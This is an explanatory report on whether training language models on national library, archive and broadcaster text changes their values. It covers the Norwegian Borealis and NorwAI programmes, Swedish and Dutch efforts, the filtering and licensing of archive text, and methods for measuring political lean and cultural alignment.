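# Do national-heritage corpora change the values of the language models trained on them?

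## What heritage corpora are and how training text can shape a model's values

A heritage corpus is training text for language models that comes from the collections of a national library, a national archive or a public broadcaster. National libraries get much of their collections through legal deposit, a law that requires publishers to give them copies of what they publish. These laws can cover much more than books. Luxembourg's law, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence meets Cultural Heritage* (2026), a volume from the Conference of European National Librarians (CENL), includes websites and "messages of any kind".

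Several governments now give such collections to developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or pay public institutions to train models on them. They do this partly for practical reasons, to get models that handle Norwegian, Swedish or Ukrainian better and to depend less on foreign companies. Many backers also expect a model trained on the nation's own writing to carry the nation's culture and values.

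That expectation is about behaviour, so researchers can test it by comparing two copies of the same model, one of which has had further training on a national library's books and a broadcaster's transcripts. If that copy judged a moral dilemma differently, picked another party in a voting-advice quiz, or answered in another voice, it would mean that the archive had changed the model's dispositions, which are its stable tendencies in what it favours, refuses or assumes across many prompts.

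### How a model learns from text

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The developer runs a passage through the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. After many billions of these steps, the model has learned grammar, facts, styles and patterns of argument, because these all help predict the next word.

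Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to be helpful. Given a question, it may well produce another question, since questions often come in lists. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example instructions with good answers, and on judgements about which of two answers is better. Much of what users see as a chatbot's character comes from this stage, including when it refuses and whether it gives opinions.

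Pretraining from nothing costs a great deal, and national programmes often avoid it. They take a model that somebody else has already pretrained and carry on with next-word training on new text. This is continued pretraining, and a model started this way is warm-started. Norway's National Library works like this. At a launch in August 2026 its IT director, Wilfred Østgulen, explained that the library takes open models from Google and trains them further on Norwegian data, because it would otherwise stand no chance, as Nygård-Hansen (2026), in *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles*, reports. The archive text in such a model has to shift tendencies that Google's training has already put there. The library's contract with rights holders, Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), leaves that earlier training outside its scope. (The contract also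 uses "base models" in a sense of its own, for whatever pretrained models the library starts from.)

How far new text can shift a model depends in part on the data mixture, the shares of different sources in the training text. NorwAI, a research centre in Trondheim, released Norwegian models in 2024. Its director, Gulla, acknowledges that some users have since questioned the choice and balance of sources, and he calls the debate important and difficult in *Large Language Models in 2025 and Beyond*.

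An archive's share of all training text can be a misleading guide to its influence. Suppose, with invented figures, that archive text makes up 2 per cent of all the training text but 60 per cent of the Norwegian passages about farm subsidies. In the archive passages 70 per cent of writers favour the subsidies, and in the other Norwegian passages 40 per cent do. A model that predicted perfectly would continue a neutral Norwegian opening on the subject in favour of subsidies with a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58. Without the archive, the probability would be 0.40. The archive would hardly change how the model continued an English opening, because it supplies almost none of the English text on the subject. This calculation is a first approximation, because real models carry some of what they learn from one topic or language to another. It also describes a base model, and post-training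 may override the result.

### By what routes text could alter dispositions

Opinions can shape a model's values most directly through how often they appear in the training text, as in the subsidy example. If most of the text on a subject leans one way, the model's most likely continuation leans that way too.

Opinion pieces are only part of any archive, and text that doesn't argue for anything can also affect a model, for example through its style. Parliamentary records, school textbooks and radio bulletins are formal and rarely use the first person, and a model trained on them may carry some of that style into its replies. If the people who wrote in that style mostly shared certain assumptions, a prompt that elicits the style may also elicit the assumptions.

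Associations between topics are a less obvious influence. If a newspaper collection mentions a minority mainly in crime reports, a model that learns which words appear together will associate the group with crime, even if every article is accurate and none is hostile. That association can then affect what the model writes when a user asks for a short story or a job reference.

Omission is the hardest route to detect because readers of an archive won't see what it lacks. Collections of published material hold little from people who could not get into print. Omission can also be indirect. If a developer cuts recent web text to make room for old books, the model no longer learns from that text, and a change in its answers may come from the cut rather than from the added books. NorwAI's *NorLLM*, a guide to the centre's models, describes a similar problem with facts, in which a model trained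 on incomplete data produces plausible, grammatical sentences that have little to do with reality.

### Four things that a corpus might change

Public discussion often treats several kinds of change as one, though each needs separate evidence. The table gives one invented question for each kind, all about Vinmonopolet, the Norwegian state-owned chain with a monopoly on selling wine and spirits in shops. Nynorsk and Bokmål are the two written standards of Norwegian.

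| What might change | Invented question | What would show a change |
|---|---|---|
| Language skill | "Rewrite this notice about Vinmonopolet's opening hours in Nynorsk." | Fewer errors of grammar and idiom |
| Cultural knowledge (what a model knows about a culture) | "Why did Norway set up Vinmonopolet?" | A fuller and more accurate account |
| Expressed values or political lean | "Should the state keep the monopoly?" | A steady move towards yes or no across many wordings |
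| Persona (the character and voice a model presents by default) | "My brother drinks too much at family dinners. What should I do?" | A different manner, for instance drier or more formal, even where the advice is the same |

A gain in the first row does not prove a change in the third. A model can write faultless Nynorsk and still express the view of the monopoly that it learned from American web text and previously gave in English. Greater knowledge does not prove a change either. A century of newspapers contains arguments for and against the monopoly, and a model that has learned both may describe the dispute better without taking a side. Conversely, a modest amount of one-sided text might change the model's answer to the third question without changing its grammar or its grasp of history.

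A model's persona can likewise differ from its political lean. A Norwegian user may find a reserved, slightly official tone familiar and assume that the model's answers reflect Norwegian opinions, even though nobody has measured whether they do.

Better language skill can also be mistaken for a change in values. Suppose a model half understands Norwegian survey questions and answers them almost at random. After training on the archive, it understands them and answers consistently. Its answers may now be closer to what Norwegians say in surveys, but they may also be the same answers it always gave in English. A test that used only Norwegian questions, before and after training, would make better comprehension look like a shift in values.

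### The main programmes

Norway's programme grew out of two decades of digitisation. *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts*, an article by Brygfjeld, the National Library's special adviser on AI, reports that the library has a legal duty to collect and preserve published material, and that by March 2025 it had digitised nearly all books published in the country and large portions of its newspapers and journals. In the 2025 budget, Parliament asked the library to provide language models for Norwegian society, and set aside NOK 20 million for the library and another NOK 20 million for computing. The mandate covers Bokmål, Nynorsk and the Sami languages, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*.

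Copyright was an obstacle to using recent text. On 19 December 2025 the library signed an agreement with Kopinor, which represents authors, publishers and the press, and the state now pays NOK 45 million a year for the use of newspaper text. According to Nasjonalbiblioteket's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), the library's annual report, the articles must be at least one year old. The library announced its Borealis models on 26 May 2026 and launched versions trained on the newspapers on 10 August. Sigma2, the state company that supplied the computing, confirms in *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) that the newspaper text was used in both pretraining and fine-tuning, a form of post-training. NorwAI trains models separately, and its corpus includes transcripts from NRK, the public broadcaster.

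Two Swedish efforts are easy to confuse, partly because both involve a figure of SEK 40 million. One belongs to the National Library of Sweden, which has collected virtually everything written in Swedish over 500 years. An older count, in The Decoder's *Sweden's National Library trains AI on 500 years of data*, put the holdings at 16 petabytes, growing by 50 terabytes a month. The library's laboratory, KBLab, opened in 2019 and trains models on digitised newspapers, audio recordings and other archival material. The government's 2026 budget gave the library SEK 40 million for AI, of which 30 million pays for storage and computing, according to CENL's *Strengthening Swedish AI* (2026). University of Gothenburg's *Språkbanken and the National Library of Sweden collaborate on the AI models* adds that the planned models are for research. Users have downloaded KBLab's models more than six million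 times, but that is little evidence about chatbots. The uses that CENL lists are correcting scanned text, picking out names and producing catalogue data, tasks in which a model would rarely express values.

The other Swedish effort is a new national model that Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson presented on 20 February 2026. According to the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *New Initiative Aims to Give Sweden Its Own Large-Scale AI Language Model* (2026), researchers from eight universities will build it with up to SEK 30 million in direct funding from a private foundation and a possible total of SEK 40 million. The foundation names authors, book publishers and news organisations as contributors of text, so the model is a heritage-corpus project only to the extent that library or archive holdings are added, which may well happen. Regeringen's *En nationell samordnare för svenska språkmodeller*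 (2026), a Swedish government directive of 21 May, creates a national coordinator for Swedish language models, who must report by 30 April 2029. It counts the data in Sweden's archives and public agencies as a national advantage and mentions that the National Library and the National Archives already have experience of training models.

Ukraine's State Archive Service has handed over 10 terabytes of historical documents, legal texts and manuscripts for Siaivo, the country's national model. The English-language source for this figure is a company blog post, FlipFactory's *Ukraine's State Archives Feed 10TB to National AI Model*, which credits it to the Ministry of Digital Transformation and equates it with about 70,000 books. That works out to about 140 megabytes a book, but the plain text of a book takes up roughly one megabyte. Most of the 10 terabytes is therefore probably page images,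 and the text a model could learn from may be closer to a hundredth of the volume. Sweden's petabytes may also contain much less text than their size suggests.

The Netherlands has chosen the expensive option of training a language model from scratch. The research organisation TNO is building the model, GPT-NL, with two partners and €13.5 million of public money. According to TNO's *GPT‑NL*, the reason for starting from scratch is to avoid text of unclear origin, copyright risks and personal data. This also helps a study of values, because the model isn't built on another company's pretraining. Data providers and rights holders sit on a Content Board that has a say in the model's future. GPT-NL is primarily a national programme, and its training text is a heritage corpus only to the extent that those providers are libraries, archives or broadcasters.

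Library text can also reach a model without any state programme. In March 2025 the University of Oxford announced a partnership with OpenAI under which the company would digitise texts from the Bodleian Library. In September 2026 The Guardian reported, citing internal documents, that the digitised material had gone into OpenAI's training set, which the announcement had not spelled out. Oxford denies hiding this. It describes the material as "modest in scale" and out of copyright, and says that OpenAI's use is not exclusive, according to The News International's *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training* (2026). Adding a modest set of old texts to the training data of a very large commercial model is nearly the opposite of the Norwegian case, where the library controls the later training and that training focuses on Norwegian text.

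These cases belong to a wider movement among European libraries, whose extent is only now becoming clear. CENL's first survey of its members about AI drew 26 responses from a network of 46 national libraries (CENL, 2025), and libraries with AI projects had more reason to reply than the rest. A second survey, in 2026, dealt specifically with text. In its call for responses, *Text Datasets and AI Models* (2026), CENL asked each national library for one coordinated answer by 15 August and expressed special interest in the relationship between library datasets and AI models, commercial or not. The call defined a text dataset as anything from a downloadable corpus to a controlled-access arrangement, provided that it allows computational reuse beyond looking up single items. Lu, Ridge, Kähler and Moreux (2026) released early results in September in *Text Datasets and AI Models in European National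 Libraries*, and CENL plans a white paper on how libraries create, publish, govern and reuse such datasets. The survey's stated subject is thus the supply of text rather than its effect on models.

That supply may soon grow. In July 2026, the Dutch national library and the Europeana Foundation published a plan to combine millions of digitised public-domain books from European libraries into a single multilingual dataset ready for AI training (Open Future, *A feasibility study for a European Books Data Commons*, 2026).

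### What ministers and builders say the corpora will do

Swedish officials make the boldest claims. Language models "carry history, culture, traditions, values", Kristersson told reporters in February, according to The Star's *Sweden to develop home-grown AI model in Swedish* (2026). Sara Mazur, who heads the Wallenberg foundation, said at the same press conference that the contributed texts "reflect Swedish values and Swedish norms". She also said that the model would build on existing ones, so the Swedish text, like the Norwegian, will have to change what the model learned in earlier training.

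In its directive of 21 May, the government predicts that adapting models with Swedish material will give Swedish values and usage more influence over what language models produce. It adds that a model able to perceive Swedish values improves the chances of detecting improper influence by foreign powers. The second claim concerns cultural knowledge, since a model could recognize foreign propaganda aimed at Swedes without having Swedish values itself.

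Norwegian statements vary more. Under the agreement with Kopinor, the models "shall reflect Norwegian experience and knowledge production", wording that does not mention values. But Javier de la Rosa, head of language models at the National Library, says in information labs' interview series *Humans of AI* that he wants models that "reflect Norwegian values". According to Nygård-Hansen, the culture minister, Lubna Jaffery, stressed language, copyright and preparedness at the August launch, while the digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, spoke of competitiveness, productivity and national security.

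Brygfjeld justifies the hope by arguing that models trained mainly on data from English-speaking cultures will mirror those cultures in their behaviour, so a country needs models trained on its own data. The article also cites the Chinese model DeepSeek's handling of Chinese political issues as a sign that services adapt to political conditions. This example gives limited support to the argument, because a company can produce that behaviour in post-training or with a filter on the finished service, without any particular pretraining text. NorwAI's guide allows for this by calling for training data, fine-tuning data and alignment methods that all accord with Norwegian values. If all three matter, training on a national archive may not be enough to give a model those values.

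Other statements are less specific. TNO describes investing in an AI ecosystem "aligned with our laws, values and societal goals", which applies to the institutions around GPT-NL at least as much as to the model's answers. An OpenAI spokesperson, defending the use of the Bodleian texts, said it was important that the technology "reflects different cultures, histories and perspectives". Sweden's National Librarian, Karin Grönvall, promises only models that can handle the variation and richness of the Swedish language.

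Only Grönvall's modest promise resembles the evidence behind the Norwegian agreement. The agreement cites the library's research project Mímir as having shown that copyrighted text is valuable for training. According to the Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material*, the project analysed how such text affects linguistic quality. The larger hopes are that models will reflect Norwegian experience or give Swedish values more influence, but neither the agreement nor the Swedish directive names a measurement that could show whether this has happened.

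## Examining the archive: who selected the texts and which way they lean

A heritage corpus contains only part of what a nation has written. Publishers, librarians, scanning staff, rights holders and engineers have each removed some of it, usually for reasons unrelated to opinion. If what they removed differed in outlook from what they kept, the corpus leans in a direction that nobody chose. Anyone predicting the corpus's effect on a model can therefore begin before training, by following the text through each step and measuring the political lean of what is left.

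Norway is a good case to study because the National Library, its research partners and the rights holders have all published details of their choices. However, those choices cover only the Norwegian part of a model's training text. For the library's Borealis models, Google chose the text used to train the underlying model.

### What people published and what the library received

Legal deposit applies to published works, and for most of Norwegian history publishing required money, schooling and an editor's consent. Farm labourers, servants, immigrants and Sámi speakers therefore probably appear in the collections mostly as other people described them.

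Books published in Norway don't necessarily have a Norwegian outlook either. The library's Mímir project, which tested whether copyrighted text improves models, sorted its copyrighted books by original language. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports 96,258 translated books, which supply 4.7 billion of the 18.1 billion words in the book collection. About a quarter of the book text is therefore by foreign authors, which complicates any claim that the books as a whole express national values.

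Some paywalled journalism never reached the library through deposit, and the Mímir team obtained text through separate agreements with NRK, the television channel TV 2 and the newspaper groups Amedia and Schibsted. A small opinion newspaper outside those groups could be missing from the corpus if it published mostly behind a paywall.

Unedited opinion is even harder to include. The library archives the Norwegian web and had collected 54.9 billion web addresses by the end of 2025, according to Nasjonalbiblioteket's annual report. But WebData, the project that will give researchers their first access to those pages, began only in 2025.

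### Scanning, text recognition and transcription

De la Rosa and colleagues report that the library has digitised nearly all the books, and about 85 per cent of the newspapers ever published in the country. The missing 15 per cent would shift the archive's political lean if they were largely short-lived party papers, but not if they were missing at random.

Other printed matter is much further behind. The annual report gives these holdings for the end of 2025:

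| Material | Digital collection | Analogue collection |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers (issues) | 4,640,825 | 5,817,554 |
| Periodicals (issues) | 236,620 | 2,696,082 |
| Ephemera, such as leaflets and brochures (items) | 2,173 | 2,901,293 |

The paper and digital columns do not match item for item, because the digital figures include publications that arrived as files. Even so, the digital newspaper collection is about 80 per cent as large as the paper one, compared with 9 per cent for periodicals and less than 0.1 per cent for ephemera. Campaigns, congregations and strike committees have often relied on leaflets and small journals, so the training text may lack views that newspapers ignored, even though the library holds them on paper. The gap is narrowing for periodicals. In 2025 the library scanned 4.4 million periodical pages, eleven times as many as newspaper pages.

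Software has to turn scanned pages into text. *Operationalizing a National Digital Library* (Kummervold, de la Rosa and colleagues, 2021) describes how the library did this for an early Norwegian language model. The recognition software gave every word a confidence value between 0 and 1, and the team discarded paragraphs that averaged less than 0.8 and pages that averaged less than 0.9. It also discarded everything scanned from 2006 to 2008, because recognition in those years was poor and the confidence values were too high. Faded newsprint and old typefaces tend to lower confidence, so early and cheaply printed newspapers probably lost the most text. The Mímir team later ran text recognition again on some of the material, which may have restored part of what was discarded.

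Recognition errors were especially bad in Sámi books and newspapers, where the software garbled letters that Norwegian lacks. According to the annual report, new recognition models have largely solved the problem, and the library can now start to prepare this text for training. The library still cites lack of data as a limit on its Sámi models. In the 2021 corpus, 83 per cent of the text was in Bokmål and 12 per cent in Nynorsk, while Sámi, Danish, Swedish and traces of other languages together made up 1 per cent.

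Transcribing broadcasts introduces similar losses. Speech recognition usually makes more mistakes with dialects and foreign accents, and even an accurate transcript hides the speaker's dialect if it is in standard Bokmål. NorwAI added transcripts from NRK, the public broadcaster, to its third corpus, compiled in early 2025. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (Gulla, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that text from NRK, Schibsted and the newspaper VG makes up 5.76 billion of the corpus's 88.45 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or 6.5 per cent. It does not separate NRK's share from that of the two commercial publishers, so nobody outside the project can work out how much of the corpus NRK supplied.

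### What the rights holders allow

The library's agreement with Kopinor governs the newest and most politically interesting text. It covers newspapers but not the specialised press, magazines or weeklies. This excludes trade-union magazines, professional journals and family weeklies, and so a good deal of opinion from distinct social groups.

The clause on dates is ambiguous. It covers press publications "up to one year from the date of publication", which could mean only articles less than a year old. The signed Norwegian original, Kopinor's *Avtale om bruk av opphavsrettslig beskyttet materiale i trening av norske språkmodeller*, has the same problem. Both parties read it the other way. Kopinor says in its summary that the content must be more than one year old, and the National Library of Norway explains that the year is counted back from the date it publishes a model, so the cutoff moves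 forward with each release.

Practice seems to be stricter. Pernille Børset, head of legal affairs at the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association, says that training can so far use only content up to the end of 2024 (Greger, 2026, *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul*). The models released in August 2026 were therefore not trained on licensed newspaper coverage of the September 2025 parliamentary election. Any position in their output on an issue that arose in that campaign must come from other text.

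Any rights holder may also exclude its works from future training, and may list single articles for removal because of privacy, defamation, copyright or "other reasons deemed relevant by the rightsholders". The library must remove the listed articles from the corpus every three months, but models it has already released stay as they are. If a socialist daily and a Christian daily both withdrew their works, the corpus would lose two distinct viewpoints but very little text.

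The agreement gives only weak protection against withdrawals that would leave the archive politically lopsided. The library may renegotiate or end the agreement if the remaining text is no longer representative "in terms of volume, language, genre, and time period", but that list does not include political viewpoint. The library alone decides which of the remaining publications go into which model. It may also use the text for post-training needed to avoid bias in its general models, but the agreement does not define bias.

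The yearly NOK 45 million rises with consumer prices, and the arrangement cannot be ended by ordinary notice before 1 January 2028. Publishers keep half and pass the other half to the staff who write text. The amounts paid could have given outsiders a rough idea of each paper's weight in the corpus, but when Greger's newspaper, Journalisten, asked for them, it received only the names of the companies.

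A parallel agreement for books is ready, but the government's 2027 budget proposal contains no money for it, according to Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), an opinion piece by leaders of three rights holders' organisations. They argue that books add long, connected reasoning and specialist knowledge that newspapers lack. They also stand to be paid, but their description of the gap is accurate enough. Norwegian copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, so without a licence the library can freely use only books by authors who died before 1956 and any that rights holders have released. A public model may then be trained on recent journalism and much older books, and miss most of what authors wrote in between.

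State documents raise few copyright problems. The library offers a corpus of 2.4 billion tokens from government websites, in Norwegian, three Sámi languages and English. Official prose makes up a larger share of the Norwegian text when rights holders allow less of their work to be used.

### What filters and sampling keep

After the lawyers have made their cuts, the engineers remove text they consider useless or repetitive. Kummervold and colleagues dropped documents of fewer than 20 words and those averaging fewer than 6 words per paragraph, to exclude cartoons and picture books. They also deleted duplicate paragraphs across the collection. Newspapers often print the same agency report, and after this step it counts once, however many papers carried it. The corpus therefore reflects the variety of what people published better than what most readers saw.

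The Mímir team used a subtler filter on text in languages other than Norwegian. It calculated each document's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a small language model trained on Wikipedia predicts the text, and used that value to help decide which documents to keep. Such a model predicts encyclopedic writing better than slang or a heated forum post, so the choice of reference text can affect the tone of the documents kept and perhaps the opinions in them.

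The team also held each language's share of the corpus constant. The copyrighted books and newspapers came to 26.1 billion words, but the corpus that included them was 42.0 billion words larger than the one without them, partly because the team added foreign-language text to keep the proportions. The two corpora therefore differ by more than the Norwegian archive.

NorwAI's filters changed the mix of writers more visibly. Its first corpus included tweets from 2012 to 2022 and Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. In 2024 the centre removed all the social media text and added professional journalism, which shifted the balance from unedited posts towards edited writing. In the third corpus, National Library material makes up about a quarter of the tokens and web crawls more than half. Over the three versions, Nynorsk rose from 1.1 to 5.2 per cent of the Norwegian portion, and Sámi from zero to 0.155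 per cent.

Following the steps in this way identifies groups and genres that may be scarce. It cannot show which way the archive leans overall, since one omission may push it to the left and another to the right. Finding the overall lean requires measuring the text that survived.

### Measuring the lean of a text collection

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) worked out a method for English. They studied three families of open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training text is public and barely overlaps. They drew 200,000 documents at random from most of the collections and 500,000 from the largest, excluding code, mathematics and documents in other languages.

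Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label covered apolitical texts as well as balanced or centrist ones. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the other model's label counted. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma's label counted.

| Training text | Used for | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
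|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Post-training on example answers, OLMo 3 | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | Post-training on preferences, OLMo 3 | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

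Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every collection. The post-training sets contain less political text than the pretraining sets, but their political text is more one-sided. Anyone examining a Norwegian model's training text should therefore include both, especially because the National Library used newspapers at both stages.

The pair of models makes labelling errors, and it misses left-leaning text more often than right-leaning text. On 2,923 American news articles with human labels, it found 59 per cent of the left-leaning articles and 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones. On a second test set, drawn from the Dolma training text, it found 81 and 89 per cent. The true ratios could therefore be higher than those in the table.

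A less obvious problem is that the models labelled some neutral documents as political, including 14 per cent of the neutral news articles. Their error rate on ordinary web pages must be far lower, because they labelled only about 6 per cent of Dolma 3 as political. But Dolma 3 contains so many neutral pages that if the models mislabelled just 1 per cent of them, about a sixth of its "political" documents would not be political. The second test set contained no neutral documents, so it cannot be used to measure this error rate.

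To check this without a classifier, the researchers matched web addresses to 94 American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80 and 86 per cent of the matched documents in the three collections that record addresses. This also suggests a left lean, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because 74 of the 94 outlets, or 79 per cent, were left-leaning.

### From left and right to particular policies

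A left-to-right ratio says little about any one question, so Ceron and colleagues also calculated a stance score for each of eight policies. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether a document supported the policy, opposed it or did neither. With S as the number of supporting documents and O as the number of opposing ones,

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

The paper's text describes S as the number of opposing documents, but its tables make sense only if S is the number of supporting ones. In The Pile, for example, 971 documents supported an expanded welfare state and 447 opposed it, which gives (971 − 447) / 1,418 = +0.37. For liberal economic policy, meaning free markets and deregulation, 611 supported it and 1,680 opposed it, which gives −0.47.

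A plus sign means support for the named policy, whichever side favours it, so both results above lean left. The formula ignores neutral documents and the total amount of text, so a collection with 14 relevant documents can have the same score as one with 14,000.

Judging stance is difficult for people too. Two annotators labelled 200 documents, and their agreement averaged 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. It ranged from 0.89 on environmental protection to 0.48 on restrictive financial policy. Measured against the final human labels, about 78 per cent of GPT-5.4 mini's category assignments were correct, and the model found about 84 per cent of the cases that belonged in a category.

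The researchers then gave the models 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They put each statement in six versions, including a negated and a reversed one, combined these with 12 different instructions, and sampled 30 answers to every combination. This gave 2,160 answers per statement. A model's stance on a policy is the average over the relevant statements:

stance of model m on policy p = (1 / |J|) × Σ a × r

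Here J is the set of statements about the policy, a records whether agreeing with a statement means supporting or opposing the policy, and r is the model's response, from −1 to 1. A score near zero can mean that the model's answers don't consistently support or oppose the policy.

### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Across seven pairs of a model and its training text, the correlation between the model's stances and the text's averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This is the best available evidence that the lean of a model and the lean of its corpus are related, though it is weaker than the high correlation makes it seem.

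Each correlation is calculated from eight points, one per policy. For Falcon 2 the estimate is 0.88, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which often failed to give a valid answer, the estimate is 0.66 and the interval includes zero. Five of the seven pairings involve versions of OLMo 3, so the average is much weaker evidence than it would be if all seven were independent.

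The choice of policies also helps produce a high correlation. Support for four of them counts as left-leaning and support for the other four as right-leaning. If both the text and the model lean left on every policy, both will score high on the first four and low on the other four, and the correlation will be strong even if the strength of their stances within each group hardly matches. There is some sign that the strength matches too, because law and order had the weakest stance in most of the training collections and most of the models.

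A correlation also doesn't measure how much a model's stance changes with its corpus's stance. If a model's stance were always exactly a quarter of its corpus's, the correlation would still be 1, so a library could not use the 0.88 to estimate how far new text would move a model.

The largest difficulty is that, as the paper also reports, differently curated corpora have very similar stances. The four pretraining collections lean the same way on all eight policies, and the correlations between them average 0.96. RefinedWeb, Falcon 2's training text, correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.956. Since Falcon 2's answers correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.88, they must also correlate with Dolma 3 at 0.70 or more, although Dolma 3 was assembled for a different model. The results therefore cannot show that a model takes its views from its own corpus in particular. Something common to most English web text would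 explain them equally well, and Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative rather than causal.

Given this similarity, swapping one filtered web crawl for another will probably not change a model's politics much, though the strength of the collections' leanings did differ on foreign and economic policy. A national archive could differ more from the web than web crawls differ from one another, because it contains edited text, older text and another language, but only measurement can show whether it does.

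An experiment that changes the training text avoids most of these problems. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park, Liu and Tsvetkov did this by training existing models further on partisan text. Ceron and colleagues cite the paper among studies which found that such steering can change a model's political lean slightly. It supports the idea that text can cause a shift, but the experimenters chose their text for its partisanship. Partisan text is much less concentrated in an archive, because a deposit library collects the arguments of all sides.

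### Adapting the method to a national archive

The English method would not transfer to Norway unchanged. Its instructions to the classifier define left as Democratic or progressive and right as Republican or conservative, and list American phrases such as "death tax" and "pro-life". In Norway, support for public health care barely separates the main parties, and old divisions over EU membership, Nynorsk and rural settlement cut across left and right. A classifier built on today's party lines would also misclassify much of a nineteenth-century newspaper. Norway's Liberal party, for example, has been called Venstre, "Left", since 1884 but has often governed with the Conservatives in recent decades.

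The National Library does have a starting point. Kummervold and colleagues tested whether their early model could tell members of the right-wing Progress Party from members of the Socialist Left Party, using 6,000 speeches given in Parliament between 1998 and 2016. The model scored 81.8 out of 100. Sorting speeches from two politically distant parties is much easier than judging local news, but the result shows that software can detect party signals in Norwegian text.

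Outsiders could not easily do this analysis on the newspaper corpus, because the agreement gives the library no right to share the corpus with third parties. The library could do it instead and publish the stance scores without releasing any articles.

### A baseline for predicting the effect

Once the archive and the other training text each have a stance score, simple arithmetic gives a first prediction for the mixture. Take an invented case. Of 1,000 documents that take a side on some policy, 100 come from the archive and 900 from elsewhere. The archive is evenly divided, with 50 documents in favour and 50 against, so its stance is 0. The others stand at +0.4, with 630 in favour and 270 against. Together that makes 680 in favour and 320 against:

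(680 − 320) / 1,000 = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.4 = +0.36

Under proportional mixing, the archive would therefore lower the stance from +0.40 to +0.36. As in the earlier farm subsidies example, the weights must be shares of the documents that take a side on that policy, ideally in the language of the question, not shares of all the text.

A shift of 0.04 is small on a scale from −1 to 1. This perfectly balanced archive would have to supply a quarter of the relevant documents to bring the stance down to +0.30. Sampling error can also hide a shift of 0.04. If a sample contains 1,418 documents that take a side, as The Pile's did on welfare, a stance near +0.4 has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way. Scoring the archive and the other text separately and then combining the results is therefore better than comparing scores for the mixture with and without the archive.

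The result is a baseline for predicting how a model's answers will shift. It describes only the text, so the actual shift may be larger or smaller, for instance because training repeats some sources. The baseline is still useful because whoever makes the claim has to commit to a direction and a size before the model is trained.

Half of the calculation cannot be done for Borealis because Google has not published the text it used to train its open models. The closest substitute is the Google model's answers to the same Norwegian questions, recorded before the library starts training it.

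## Choosing a test that can detect a change in values

Comparing a model's answers before and after archive training helps only if the questions can detect a change in values. A quiz on Norwegian history would miss a shift in political lean, and a survey might show a shift when the model has only become more likely to pick the last option on a list. Asking both versions the same questions can show whether the archive changed the model, but researchers also need to know how Norwegians answer to tell whether it made the model more Norwegian.

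### What each kind of test measures

Survey tests ask a model questions from opinion polls. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about family, religion, work and politics since 1981. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) combines 353 World Values Survey questions with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's international polls in a collection called GlobalOpinionQA. The collection includes each country's answers, so researchers can measure how close a model's answers are to them. Its questions suit international comparison, but few concern disputes that divide Norwegians.

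Ceron and colleagues used statements from voting-advice websites, which are closer to domestic politics. The Political Compass Test is a related online questionnaire that uses 62 propositions to place the respondent on an economic and a social scale.

*MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions collected natively in 11 language groups, and found that models with strong multilingual skills could still do badly on local facts. The paper calls this an illusion of cultural alignment, but its questions have right answers, so they test cultural knowledge rather than values.

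In a moral dilemma, by contrast, both options are defensible. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) contains 224 short scenarios about subjects such as family, work and education. In each, the model must choose between sacred and secular values, or between obedience and emancipation. The model's score is the share of its choices on one side. Dilemmas can uncover values that no party programme mentions. But nobody has tested these scenarios on people, so we cannot tell from a score whether a model's values resemble those of Norwegians.

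In the most realistic tests, models produce ordinary writing, such as advice to a friend or an opinion piece. People or another model then compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Only this kind of test captures persona well, because a multiple-choice answer has no tone. It is also the most expensive kind, and the judges' own preferences affect the result.

### How a cultural-alignment score works

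Durmus and colleagues record the probability that a model gives to each answer option and compare it with the share of a country's respondents who chose that option. Some researchers first weight the respondents so that the sample better represents the population, as in *Mind the Gap* (2026). The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which *CultureBank* (2024) writes out in full. With P for the population's shares, Q for the model's and M for the average of the two,

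distance = √(½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)), where D(P‖M) = Σ P × log₂(P / M)

The sum runs over the answer options. The distance is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they have no option in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity score, and the model's cultural alignment is the average similarity over all questions.

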